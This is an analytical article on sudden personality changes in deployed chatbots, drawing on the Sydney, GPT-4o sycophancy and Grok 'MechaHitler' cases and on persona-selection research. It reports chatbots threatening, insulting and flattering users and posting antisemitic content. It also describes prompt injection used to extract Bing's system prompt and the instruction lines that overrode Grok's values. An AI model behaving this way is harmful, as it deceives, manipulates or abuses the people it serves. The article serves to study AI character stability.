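# What sudden personality changes in deployed chatbots show about how stable their characters are

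## What would it mean for a chatbot's character to be stable?

In February 2023 Microsoft put a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, into its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which users came to know as Sydney, began to threaten people with blackmail, profess love and voice existential woes (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, 2023). On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The company began to withdraw the update three days later (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). In July 2025 a faulty update fed outdated instructions to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, for 16 hours, according to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. During that time Grok posted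 antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler".

All three are persona swings, meaning marked changes in a deployed chatbot's manner, values or self-description that its developer did not intend or soon reversed. Whether they show that these characters are unstable depends on how a chatbot gets its character and which part of the system had changed.

### From predicting text to playing a part

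A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. Shanahan and colleagues write this as a conditional distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where each w is a token. To produce a passage, the software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the network on an enormous collection of human writing, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, until its predictions come close to what people wrote. This phase is called pre-training. It produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has not yet been shaped into an assistant.

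Although that procedure doesn't refer to characters, a model learns to represent them because text has speakers, and a speaker's traits help to predict the next line. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what Linda believes, what David wants and that he is hiding it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a persona as the set of hidden characteristics (traits, values, style) that persist across documents from one speaker. A base model's training text includes jilted lovers and murderous science-fiction computers as well as patient teachers, and the model can continue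 in any of these voices.

The model can also serve as a crude assistant. The developer formats a document as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", inserts the user's request and lets the model write the Assistant's next line. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 set-up that opened with fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant behaved helpfully, so the most likely continuation was another helpful reply. The helpfulness comes entirely from those samples, and if they were rude instead, the model should produce a rude assistant.

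Commercial developers therefore add post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. They first train the network on example answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which a score called the reward signal makes answers more or less likely. Both steps change the weights, so the result no longer depends on sample conversations. The assistant character is the persona that post-training makes the default in conversations with users.

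Marks and colleagues condense this history into two claims, which they call the persona selection model. Pre-training teaches a network to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant, which is the one users mainly interact with. They don't claim the idea is original, and they credit earlier statements of it, including those by the pseudonymous writer janus in 2022 and Shanahan and colleagues in 2023.

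The second claim has a more exact form, borrowed from probability theory. Before post-training, the network holds something like a spread of hypotheses about who the Assistant is: helpful, rude, manipulative. Each training example, a request x with an answer y, then works as evidence. For a candidate character c,

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c),

which means that a character gains weight to the extent that it would have given that answer to that request. Many thousands of patient answers favour a patient character. They also favour whatever else tends to go with patience in human writing, and so the model predicts that training on one trait can shift others. The equation describes how the training behaves on this view, and nobody has shown that the network carries out the calculation.

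The outcome is still a distribution over characters, which is what matters most for stability. If training has gone well, most of the weight is on one sort of character, but others keep some weight, and both chance and context can bring out a different variant. Marks and colleagues explicitly do not claim that there is a single, coherent Assistant that stays consistent across contexts. Someone who accepts the persona selection model can therefore still believe either that assistant characters are stable or that they are fragile.

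Recent work supports the idea that the Assistant draws on the same stock of traits as other characters. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), the Assistant took on traits of human characters after fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. The examples were all third-person stories about those characters and gave no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like. It is less clear how much of a chatbot's behaviour the persona explains. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, leaves open whether post-training also produces goals that belong to no persona.

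### What the instructions and the conversation add

Post-training sets a chatbot's default character, but each answer also depends on the text the model is given, and users do not see all of that text. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer, or a business building on the developer's model (an operator), places before every conversation. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) published a comparison of two system prompts that ChatGPT had used in April 2025, which a user had got the chatbot to reveal. One contained the line "Over the course of the conversation, you adapt to the user's tone and preference." OpenAI describes ChatGPT as having a designed "default personality", and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* it lists both training techniques and system prompts as ways to steer the model.

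The conversation follows the system prompt and grows with every turn. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the opening instructions can give only a brief sketch of a character, which the conversation then extends or overwrites. A user who writes as though in a love story gives the chatbot material for replying as a lover, perhaps without meaning to.

"Role play with large language models" uses the game of twenty questions to illustrate how loosely a chatbot is committed to a character. A person asked to think of an object would pick one and stick to it while you guessed. A chatbot, unless it has somewhere to write down a choice, generates each yes-or-no answer to fit the earlier ones. If you give up, ask for the object and then regenerate the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well. On the paper's account, the model likewise holds a range of characters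 consistent with the text so far, and each new line narrows or shifts that range.

Shanahan and colleagues, however, focused on base models and set aside the effects of later training. Their picture of a model improvising without a fixed role describes base models well. Sudden personality changes in deployed chatbots might help show how far post-training gives a model a settled character.

Changes to the weights, the system prompt and the conversation also differ in how many conversations they affect and how long they last. New weights affect every conversation with that model until the developer replaces them. An edited system prompt affects every conversation that runs under it, but the developer can undo the edit in minutes. What a user types normally affects only that conversation.

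### Consolidation, and what can stay the same

Consolidation is the degree to which one character persists across contexts, instructions and further training. A base model has hardly any, since changing the opening text is enough to change the character. A fully consolidated character would be one that no prompt or retraining could shift, and no developer claims to have made one.

A persona can persist even when behaviour varies. Minder and colleagues point out that someone may write formally at work and casually with friends and still have one persona, because the way that person responds to each situation is constant. If you know the persona and the situation, you can predict the behaviour. Anthropic's published guidance for Claude sets a similar target, that tone and approach may adapt to the setting while character and values should stay fundamentally the same. Anthropic also describes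 Claude there as one character among many that the underlying network can compute, and acknowledges that the persona in control may turn out to be less stable than the company hopes. The guidance is a statement of intent, and whether training achieves it has to be tested.

It helps to keep apart three things that might be stable.

- Manner covers tone, warmth, humour, length and the readiness to flatter.
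- Values are what the chatbot favours and refuses when considerations conflict, for instance whether it will tell a user something unwelcome.
- Self-description is the name it gives, what it takes itself to be, and any feelings or history it claims.

A chatbot's manner and its values can change separately. A bank may have its chatbot answer under another name and in a stiffer tone, and nobody would call that a change of values. A chatbot can also keep its name and friendly voice but stop correcting people's mistakes, which is more serious and harder to notice in a single exchange. Sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, involves both manner and values, because it starts with the chatbot's tone and ends up affecting what it is willing to endorse.

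Minder and colleagues suspect that values stay shallow because models are usually trained to be assistants only after they have learned nearly everything else. To test this, they trained small models from scratch and inserted short first-person reflections, in the voice of the assistant they wanted, into about a tenth of the pre-training documents. One version was trained on these reflections from the start of pre-training and another only in the last stage. Both then received the same post-training. The early version followed the researchers' written principles more closely. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, whereas the late version ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models trained without the reflections. On moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, the early version's advantage in avoiding the risky choice was about 4 percentage points in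 the smaller models and 19 in the larger ones.

However, the late version did better than the early one against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to comply with harmful requests. So a model can resist hostile prompts fairly well while its values remain close to what they would have been anyway, and a single score for consolidation would hide the difference between the two. The largest of these models had 3 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial chatbot has, so the figures themselves may not apply to such chatbots.

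### Five questions to ask of a swing

Two swings can look much alike in screenshots and have quite different causes. Five questions help to separate them.

1. What did someone change: the conversation, the system prompt or the weights? Outsiders often cannot tell. They see the answers, while the instructions and the training are in the developer's hands, so much rests on leaks and on what the company chooses to publish.

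2. How large was the change? A character that gives way after one stray remark is weaker than one that gives way after hours of pressure. Size is awkward to measure, though. A single line of instructions can ask for a great deal, and a long training run can alter very little.

3. How many traits moved? If only the tone shifted, the chatbot may have picked up a habit. If tone, values and self-description all shifted together, in directions that the change did not specify, a different persona is the more natural explanation.

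4. Did the new behaviour persist? It may vanish with the next change of subject, last to the end of the conversation, or turn up in fresh conversations with users who did nothing to invite it.

5. Did undoing the change restore the old character? Deleting a line from the system prompt leaves the weights as they were, so if the old manner returns, the network had kept the capacity for it throughout. Reinstalling earlier weights is a different operation, and a successful one is much less informative.

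### Three readings

One reading of a sudden personality change is that the chatbot's character was fragile. On this view, post-training had only weakly favored one persona over many others, and modest pressure was enough to bring out a different one. If so, small changes should have disproportionate effects, including on traits that nobody had tried to change. This reading fits Shanahan and colleagues' account, in which a user can lead a chatbot into an unintended role without trying.

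A second reading is that the character stays the same and the change in behavior comes from its instructions. Developers train assistants to follow system prompts, so an assistant that turns crude when its prompt calls for crudeness may be following instructions as it always does. xAI explained the July 2025 episode this way, blaming a faulty system prompt rather than the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

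A stable character that is following instructions is hard to tell apart from a character that the instructions have changed, because in both cases the old behaviour should return once the offending text is removed. Behaviour that the instructions did not cover is better evidence. An obedient character should change only in the respects the instructions mention and keep the rest, including its refusals. But if a chatbot would adopt any values that its instructions named, it would be odd to call its values stable, even though its willingness to follow instructions might be very stable.

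On the third reading, further training had replaced one stable character with another. The day before the GPT-4o rollback, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had trained and deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted. That the model also had a whole new character is a stronger claim. If it did, the new behaviour should appear in ordinary conversations without special prompting and persist when the instructions change. The new character might be as stable as the old one. A successful rollback would not count against this reading, because reinstalling the earlier weights restores the earlier character whether it was weak or strong.

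## What did Bing's Sydney show in 2023?

Most of what the public knows about Sydney comes from screenshots, two journalists' long conversations with it and a few short posts by Microsoft. These sources are enough to establish the order of events, but they contain much less information about the causes. We need to know the causes to tell whether the episode is evidence about trained assistant characters.

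### From the first tests to the front page

Microsoft told The Verge that "Sydney" was an older codename for a chat feature, built on earlier models, that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes that statement and a complaint that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. Gupta wrote that Sydney became rude after being compared with a robot named Sofia, and that when Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment on them.

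Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023, according to Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024). The next day, Twitter user Kevin Liu said he had extracted its system prompt by prompt injection, which means typing text that gets a model to override or disclose its instructions. Under the prompt, the model was called Sydney but had to identify as "Bing Search" and keep the alias secret, according to the Wikipedia article *Sydney (Microsoft)*. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, also published the rules. The chatbot later found his tweet, called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality" and told him that its rules mattered more than not harming him. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #1* (2023) describes this exchange as arguably the start of the affair.

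The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected it with ten others in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023). In another of his examples, a user asked where the new Avatar film was showing nearby. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus and wrote, "You have not been a good user". Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* reports that the chatbot also called the user "unreasonable and stubborn".

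Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, tried to reproduce these exchanges with the same prompts but never could. He then asked the chatbot about von Hagen. It had found the tweet about its rules, but it said this did not bother it and that it would not seek revenge even if von Hagen harmed it. When Thompson told it to pretend the rules did not apply, it wrote several paragraphs on how it might retaliate, but the text vanished before he could save it. He coaxed and scolded it over six more messages, but it politely refused to repeat the answer.

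In a new session, Thompson sympathised with Sydney and asked it to imagine an AI that was its opposite. It came up with "Venom", described how Venom might humiliate Kevin Liu, and later produced other personas called Fury and Riley. This went on for about two hours. In his last exchange before writing about Sydney, he called it a girl and refused to apologise. It told him that he was not a good person and that it was ending the conversation.

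Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, also talked with Sydney for more than two hours that week. He concedes in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that he pushed the system out of its comfort zone. For example, he asked what the darkest part of its "shadow self" fantasised about, and the reply included making a deadly virus. But he said its declaration of love came "out of nowhere" (quoted in Hot Air's *Bing's chatbot is really scary*, 2023), and the chatbot kept returning to it when he tried to change the subject. The newspaper put the exchange on its front page.

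### Microsoft's explanation and the turn limits

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, traced the trouble to "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions". Such sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also sometimes reflected the tone of users' messages, which could lead to a style Microsoft had not intended. The company said that this took a lot of prompting and that most users would not run into it. gHacks' *More Chatting, More Learning* reported that Microsoft's own testers had missed the problem because their sessions were not usually "long or intricate".

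Mikhail Parakhin, then Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, gave a more mechanical explanation on Twitter. The software had a fault in how it tagged the lines of a conversation, so the model's input did not always make clear who had written what. If the text so far was an argument, the most likely continuation was more argument. A user who kept writing rude or strange things could get the model to predict the user's next line instead of its own reply. One would expect a network that continues documents to behave this way when the text no longer makes clear which speaker's lines it should write.

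On 17 February Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. Each new session would start with a cleared context. In a second post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, the company said the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Microsoft soon raised the limits. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported 6 turns per session and 60 per day, and Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reported a daily limit of 100 from 24 February. In March, the session limit rose to 8 and then 10, with 120 turns a day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*. By 31 March, the limits were 20 turns per session and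 200 per day, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023).

If Microsoft had changed only the turn limit, a chatbot that was calm at 5 turns and hostile at 20 would have pointed to session length as the cause, but the company changed several other things in the same weeks. It added tags to help the model distinguish the user's words, search content and its own replies, according to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*. It also offered creative, balanced and precise modes, which Parakhin said differed in their prompts and in how the company had trained the underlying models. Mollman reported that when users asked about the chatbot's feelings or about Sydney, it now replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation. Any of these changes could have kept the Sydney persona from reappearing once long sessions returned. Microsoft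 also had no earlier, well-behaved version to reinstall, so there was no rollback to learn from.

### What could have caused the hostility

Session length fits Roose's and Thompson's conversations well, and later experiments have directly measured drift in long conversations. But it does not explain every case. In the discussion under Hubinger's post, a LessWrong commenter who had used Bing only about four times described it turning defensive and suspicious over an innocuous question about ASCII art (pictures built from keyboard characters). Mirroring, which came up again in 2025 as a complaint about Grok, does not explain every case either. The Avatar exchange began with a request for cinema times, which had no hostile tone to reflect, so mirroring can explain at most how the exchange escalated after the user disputed the year.

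Commenters also disagreed about how far users had provoked the chatbot. One argued that most of the screenshots showed situations in which many people would get defensive too. Another accepted that users were needling Bing but thought its reactions were too particular and too consistent to have come from the prompts, and described it as "being poked rather than programmed". The same commenter claimed that none of these prompts would get anything remotely similar from ChatGPT or Claude, which would turn malicious only if someone asked for an evil character or the equivalent. If true, this is strong evidence that provocation alone was not enough to cause the behavior, but the claim rests on one user's experience rather than a side-by-side trial.

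Unlike ChatGPT at the time, Bing could also search the web during a conversation and add what it found to the text the model was continuing. Von Hagen's exchange depended on this, as did another of Hubinger's examples, in which a user removed every mention of Bing from a passage and asked the chatbot to translate it. The chatbot found the source of the passage and reacted to that. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, pointed out that Sydney's behavior could reinforce itself this way. Users posted Sydney's wildest replies, search engines indexed them within hours, and when the next person asked about Sydney, the search gave the model a description of how Sydney behaves. Branwen said that by 16 February Bing was retrieving his comments on the subject.

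Retrieved text did not always have that effect. The chatbot retrieved the same offending tweet when talking with Thompson, yet discussed von Hagen calmly. Thompson also found that Sydney was likely to revert to Bing when one of his questions set off an ordinary search. He thought this was because the model gave most weight to the latest answer, and Sydney would not write a list of search results.

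The system prompt plausibly explains the name and some of the odd phrasing. One commenter traced the chatbot's habit of calling its rules "confidential and permanent" to the prompt, and suspected that instructions to resist manipulation had also made it aggressive. People dispute how much of the leaked text was authentic. Branwen distrusted it because it described abilities that no such system had, such as deleting a topic from the model's knowledge on command, and because Parakhin had indicated that the real prompt included sample conversations. Another user had extracted the text many times and saw it change when Microsoft updated Bing, which a passage memorised in training should not do. The leaks were most likely partly genuine and incomplete. The rules that Liu published concern identity and secrecy, and none of them calls for threats, jealousy or love. Even if the rules are authentic,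 an assistant following them would have had no reason to produce any of these.

### The dispute over Sydney's training

Hubinger was surprised at how badly Microsoft and OpenAI had fine-tuned the model, since many of its failures seemed new or worse compared with ChatGPT. One hypothesis, which he called the scary one, was that Bing ran on a larger model and that such failures might be harder to train out of more capable models. He cited earlier Anthropic research he had worked on. A commenter replied that large models in the same research had been sycophantic, whereas Sydney quarrelled with its users. Branwen thought this contrast was too strong, because people reported that Sydney was reasonably polite until an argument started.

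In a reply to Hubinger's post, Branwen conjectured that Sydney was an unfinished GPT-4 that Microsoft had received and hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, with little or no reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). ChatGPT had gone through RLHF, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers as the reward signal.

- Sydney repeated itself, with small variations on the same opening, which is typical of base models and rare in models after RLHF.
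- ChatGPT was less than three months old, and he doubted that Microsoft could have built its own version of that training and fitted it into Bing in the time.
- Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering for these models, had publicly described simulated hostile conversations, automatic labelling of the results and fine-tuning. She had not mentioned reinforcement learning.

The conjecture may also explain the drift. Fine-tuning on good dialogues teaches a model to continue good dialogues. If a conversation becomes unlike the examples, each strange reply is added to the text the model continues from, and the errors accumulate. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so a model that drifts gets a low score and can learn to recover. Branwen thought this was why ChatGPT tended to recover from a bad turn while Sydney kept getting worse.

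Microsoft confirmed part of this in March 2023, when OpenAI announced GPT-4, by saying that the new Bing had been running on an early version of the model. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing out an unreleased version of GPT-4 without more training, because reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time.

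Branwen added a note to his comment saying that a GPT-4 without RLHF "has now been confirmed". The evidence doesn't establish this, because a model that needs more training may have had no RLHF, a little, or a lot of the wrong kind. Parakhin's remark that the three later modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" could mean that Microsoft introduced RLHF at that point, as Branwen read it, but it is equally compatible with Microsoft having used it before. Branwen suspected that the emoji and the manipulative manner came from the chatbot dialogues on which Microsoft had fine-tuned the model. One commenter offered a rival explanation, which nobody has ruled out, that the developers had used RLHF to give Bing a different character and had chosen its traits badly.

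If Branwen was right, Sydney was closer to a base model that had learned the format of an assistant than to a finished assistant character, and its collapse is weak evidence about how stable fully trained characters are. One commenter drew this conclusion at the time and considered it good news, because it meant that Sydney was not evidence against OpenAI's method. If Microsoft had instead applied RLHF in the usual way, the episode would be much stronger evidence that such characters are fragile.

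### A fragile assistant or an unchosen character?

The transcripts can be read in two opposite ways. One reading is that Microsoft had a helpful assistant, Bing, which gave way within a single conversation. In Thompson's first session, the assistant turned down six attempts in a row, which shows that it existed and could withstand some pressure. A user in the LessWrong thread who had used Bing for about a week, mostly for searches and friendly discussion, reported only one defensive episode. Microsoft said that 71 per cent of testers' ratings of Bing's answers were positive, although that figure covers search answers as well as chat.

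On the other reading, the similarity of the outbursts matters more than the collapse. With users who had never met, the chatbot acted offended, called them bad users, wrote short repetitive sentences, added emoji and threatened to report them. Thompson found that its self-description changed too. Sydney insisted it was OpenAI's partner and not its puppet, whereas Bing called itself a chat mode and rejected even the word "assistant". He quotes the pseudonymous writer janus, who guessed that a model has discrete "basins", or characters it tends to settle into, and that this was one of them. *Sydney Bing Wikipedia Article*, a draft on LessWrong by the person who wrote the Wikipedia entry, describes Sydney as a codename that the model internalised in training and that Microsoft then tried to suppress through the system prompt.

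Selection weakens the evidence for a recurrent character. Hubinger could not be certain that all his examples were real, and one reason he trusted them was that they shared the same failures and repetitive style. That is a sensible check against forgery, but it means his examples look alike partly because of how he chose them. Users also posted the replies they found most striking, and nobody published a random sample of conversations, so the share that turned hostile is unknown. After mid-February, web pages about Sydney might also have made separate conversations look alike.

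Gupta's complaint is valuable because, if genuine, it shows the same contempt and rhythm more than two months before there was any publicity for Bing to retrieve. It is less clear whether the same network produced the replies. Parakhin said that Microsoft had improved the chatbot gradually, starting with its own model and ending with OpenAI's best. If Gupta was talking to an earlier model, whatever produced the resemblance must have carried over to the later one, and the obvious candidates are Microsoft's dialogue data and its prompt.

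The two readings are compatible. On the persona selection model, each new line of a conversation shifts the odds between the characters that might be speaking:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the line with Sydney ÷ probability of the line with Bing).

If the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of Bing, and each turn of a quarrel is twice as probable in a conversation with Sydney as in one with Bing, seven such turns multiply Sydney's odds by 128 and make Sydney the likelier speaker. A retrieved page that is a hundred times as probable in a conversation with Sydney has the same effect in one step, and a page of film listings can reverse the change. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show how prompting can slowly displace a default character that holds in most sessions, and how a search can displace it abruptly. They also show that losing one character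 and gaining a particular other one can be a single event.

On this account, the helpful Bing character was not firmly established, and Sydney was the strongest of the alternatives. Sydney was not very stable either. It returned to declaring its love when Roose changed the subject, but a routine search could make it disappear, and when Thompson prompted it, it would voice other characters named Venom, Fury and Riley.

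It is harder to tell what happened to Sydney's values than to its manner. Even while describing Venom's revenge, Sydney kept adding that this would not be a nice thing to do. In about five conversations, a commenter on the LessWrong thread tried a cruder test, telling Bing that reading a certain actor's name would put the user's life in danger and then bringing up prompt injection. Bing often sounded annoyed and sometimes angry, and it ended most of the conversations, but it never gave the name. These few informal trials are weak evidence, but they suggest that the threatening tone did not come with a readiness to do harm.

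### Has Sydney come back?

Branwen predicted in February 2023 that Microsoft could not fully get rid of Sydney, because articles and transcripts about it would end up in the training data of later models. The results of *Story Imprinting* make that mechanism plausible.

About a year and a half later, Branwen returned to the thread and listed reports of Sydney-like behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and in Microsoft's Copilot, the successor to Bing's chatbot. He thought the most striking samples came from the 405-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. This is unsurprising, because a base model isn't trained to keep to one character and Sydney was well documented by 2024. The Llama samples show that Sydney had become one of the characters a model could produce, but not that it could displace a trained assistant's character.

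The best-known case in a deployed product is even weaker evidence. In February 2024, users reported that Copilot was calling itself "SupremacyAGI" and demanding worship. The prompt that circulated with those reports already contained the new name and the claim that people were legally required to worship the chatbot. Copilot failed by going along with this premise, but the character came more from the prompt and a long tradition of fiction about tyrannical computers than from anything specific to Sydney.

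Branwen expected leading commercial models to have a latent Sydney persona that was hard to bring out in normal use. He added that bringing it out might take so much prompting that everyone would say the user had induced it. That makes the prediction difficult to test from transcripts alone. A controlled test would compare two models whose training differed only in whether it included the Sydney material.

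## How did a few lines of instructions change Grok in 2025?

Grok's instructions are better documented than Sydney's, which survive only in leaks of uncertain authenticity. xAI edited Grok's instructions repeatedly in 2025, and after an embarrassment in May it began publishing system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Outsiders could then read many of the edits, and the New York Times reran several of them.

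Most of the trouble involved the version of Grok that replies on X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) explains that users tag "@grok" in a post, often to ask whether something is accurate, and the bot answers publicly, usually in under 450 characters. Earlier posts in the thread can influence the answer, so other users supply part of the text that the model continues.

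### February and May

In February, users asked Grok 3 to name the biggest spreader of misinformation on X and show its reasoning. Its response included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, confirmed the edit. He said an employee had made it "because they thought it would help" and that xAI had reversed it once users reported it, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

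This edit affected Grok's answer to one question but did not make it loyal to Musk in general. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that Grok often contradicted him, for instance on immigration and issues affecting transgender people.

The May edit also concerned one topic, but its effects spread much further. For several hours on 14 May, Grok answered questions about a baseball player's pay, the renaming of HBO Max and cuts to Medicaid with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person or release the wording. Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci a supposed text of the edit, but a chatbot can easily invent one.

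In the baseball reply, Grok called the genocide claim "highly debated" and listed arguments for it, but added that South African courts had called the narrative "imagined" and that official statements treated farm attacks as part of general crime. The edit therefore influenced the subject of the reply more than its conclusion. Platformer compared the episode with Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic amplified the parts of the chatbot's network that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, so that it mentioned the bridge whatever people asked. Platformer concluded that chatbots ultimately express what their creators tell them to. The baseball reply supports this only in part, because whoever made the edit presumably did not want Grok to mention the courts' ruling.

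In the same week, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI also linked this to the unauthorised edit, according to *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office. If an instruction about South Africa changed what Grok said about a separate historical fact, that would be evidence that its character is fragile. But the edit may have covered more than South Africa, and outsiders cannot check without seeing its wording.

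xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review, and that a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The task force's letter, sent after the events of July, asked what had become of the promised checks.

### Two changes in July

For weeks Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". In June he asked X users for statements that were politically incorrect but true, to use as training material. Many of the replies were false. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

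Over that holiday weekend, xAI changed Grok's public system prompt. One new line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and another told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Grok soon told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes Lucas Hansen, a programmer and cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, who attributed the tilt to the new prompt. An update two months earlier had already warned Grok against automatically deferring to mainstream sources, but Hansen considered the new one more aggressive.

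At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, xAI made a separate change to code upstream of the bot, software that helps assemble the text the model receives. The update unexpectedly added a set of old instructions to that text. They stayed in force for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot on X at 3:13 the next afternoon.

During those hours Grok repeated a meme about Jewish surnames, named Hitler as the person best suited to deal with "anti-white hate" and embraced the name "MechaHitler", from a video game. Around the time of the shutdown, the account condemned Nazism "unequivocally" and blamed the posts on "an earlier model iteration". xAI did not mention an earlier model in its later explanation.

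Later accounts often merge these events. For example, *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) attributes the July posts to "unauthorized changes", which was xAI's explanation for the May incident. The paper's record of the published edits is more useful and fills in the rest of the sequence.

| Date in July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|
| 4–7 | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" line to the public prompt (Czopek) |
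| 7, 11 PM | A code update restores old instructions to the bot on X |
| 8, 3:13 PM | xAI disables the bot on X |
| 9 | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line (Neumann and colleagues) |
| 12 | xAI adds a line with similar wording (Neumann and colleagues) |
| 15 | xAI adds a line requiring "independent analysis" and deletes one that allowed vulgarity (Neumann and colleagues) |

### How old instructions overrode the bot's values

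xAI published its explanation on 12 July, and the page *Groks instructies* reproduces the technical part in full. The update had added eleven instructions. Some were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post or admitting when an answer was a guess. To find the ones that mattered, xAI ran ablations, which means taking parts out and checking whether the behaviour goes away. It identified three "operative lines".

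- One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- The last began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and told the bot not to repeat information already in the post.

xAI says these lines led the bot to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances" so that its answers would engage the user. They also caused it to reinforce whatever leanings users had already introduced, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. Grok gave priority to fitting in with the previous posts when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

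The lines might have reinforced one another. Suppose a thread opens with an antisemitic joke. The instruction to reflect the tone favours a reply in the same vein. A refusal would be dull, and repeating the joke is against the rules, so the bot has to add something. The line about offending people removes an obvious reason for restraint. Grok's answer then becomes part of the thread, so the next reply has a nastier tone to match. Branwen suspected the same kind of feedback in Sydney, but here the developer had instructed the bot to match the tone.

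The appended instructions also told Grok to stick strongly to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality". If xAI's account is right, this general statement of principle affected Grok's behavior less than the specific directions about style in the same prompt.

Grok may have changed in ways its instructions didn't mention. An instruction to match the tone of a hateful post arguably covers a hateful reply, but it doesn't cover hatred that Grok introduced. In one exchange described by Maginative (2025), a user asked Grok to identify a person in a screenshot. Grok gave the name Cindy Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and made an insinuation about her surname. The account was a troll's and its post was vicious, but the user's request was ordinary, and Grok seems to have added the surname remark itself. Engadget also reported Nazi references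 in replies to users who hadn't asked for anything of the kind. Screenshots can leave out earlier posts in a thread, so these cases are suggestive at best, but mirroring alone doesn't easily explain them.

xAI did not say how often each line produced extremist replies on its own, or how often all three did together. It called the instructions "deprecated", which implies that Grok had once run on them. If it had done so without calling itself MechaHitler, then the lines needed something else to have this effect, perhaps the new public prompt, a different version of the network or users who were actively trying to provoke it. The statement does not say when xAI had last used them or with which model.

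### Was permission to be "politically incorrect" enough?

Before xAI's statement, most attention went to the line in the public prompt, because that was the text people could read. Alex Mahadevan, who works on artificial intelligence at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such a system responds. "You turn the dial for politically incorrect," he said, and you get a flood of such posts.

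The order of events gives some support for this. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, a report from The Verge, describes Grok repeating antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood between Musk's announcement on 4 July and the publication of the new prompts. Those replies appear to predate the code change late on 7 July, so the old instructions cannot explain them. The new public line might explain them if it was already in use, but so might a change to the network.

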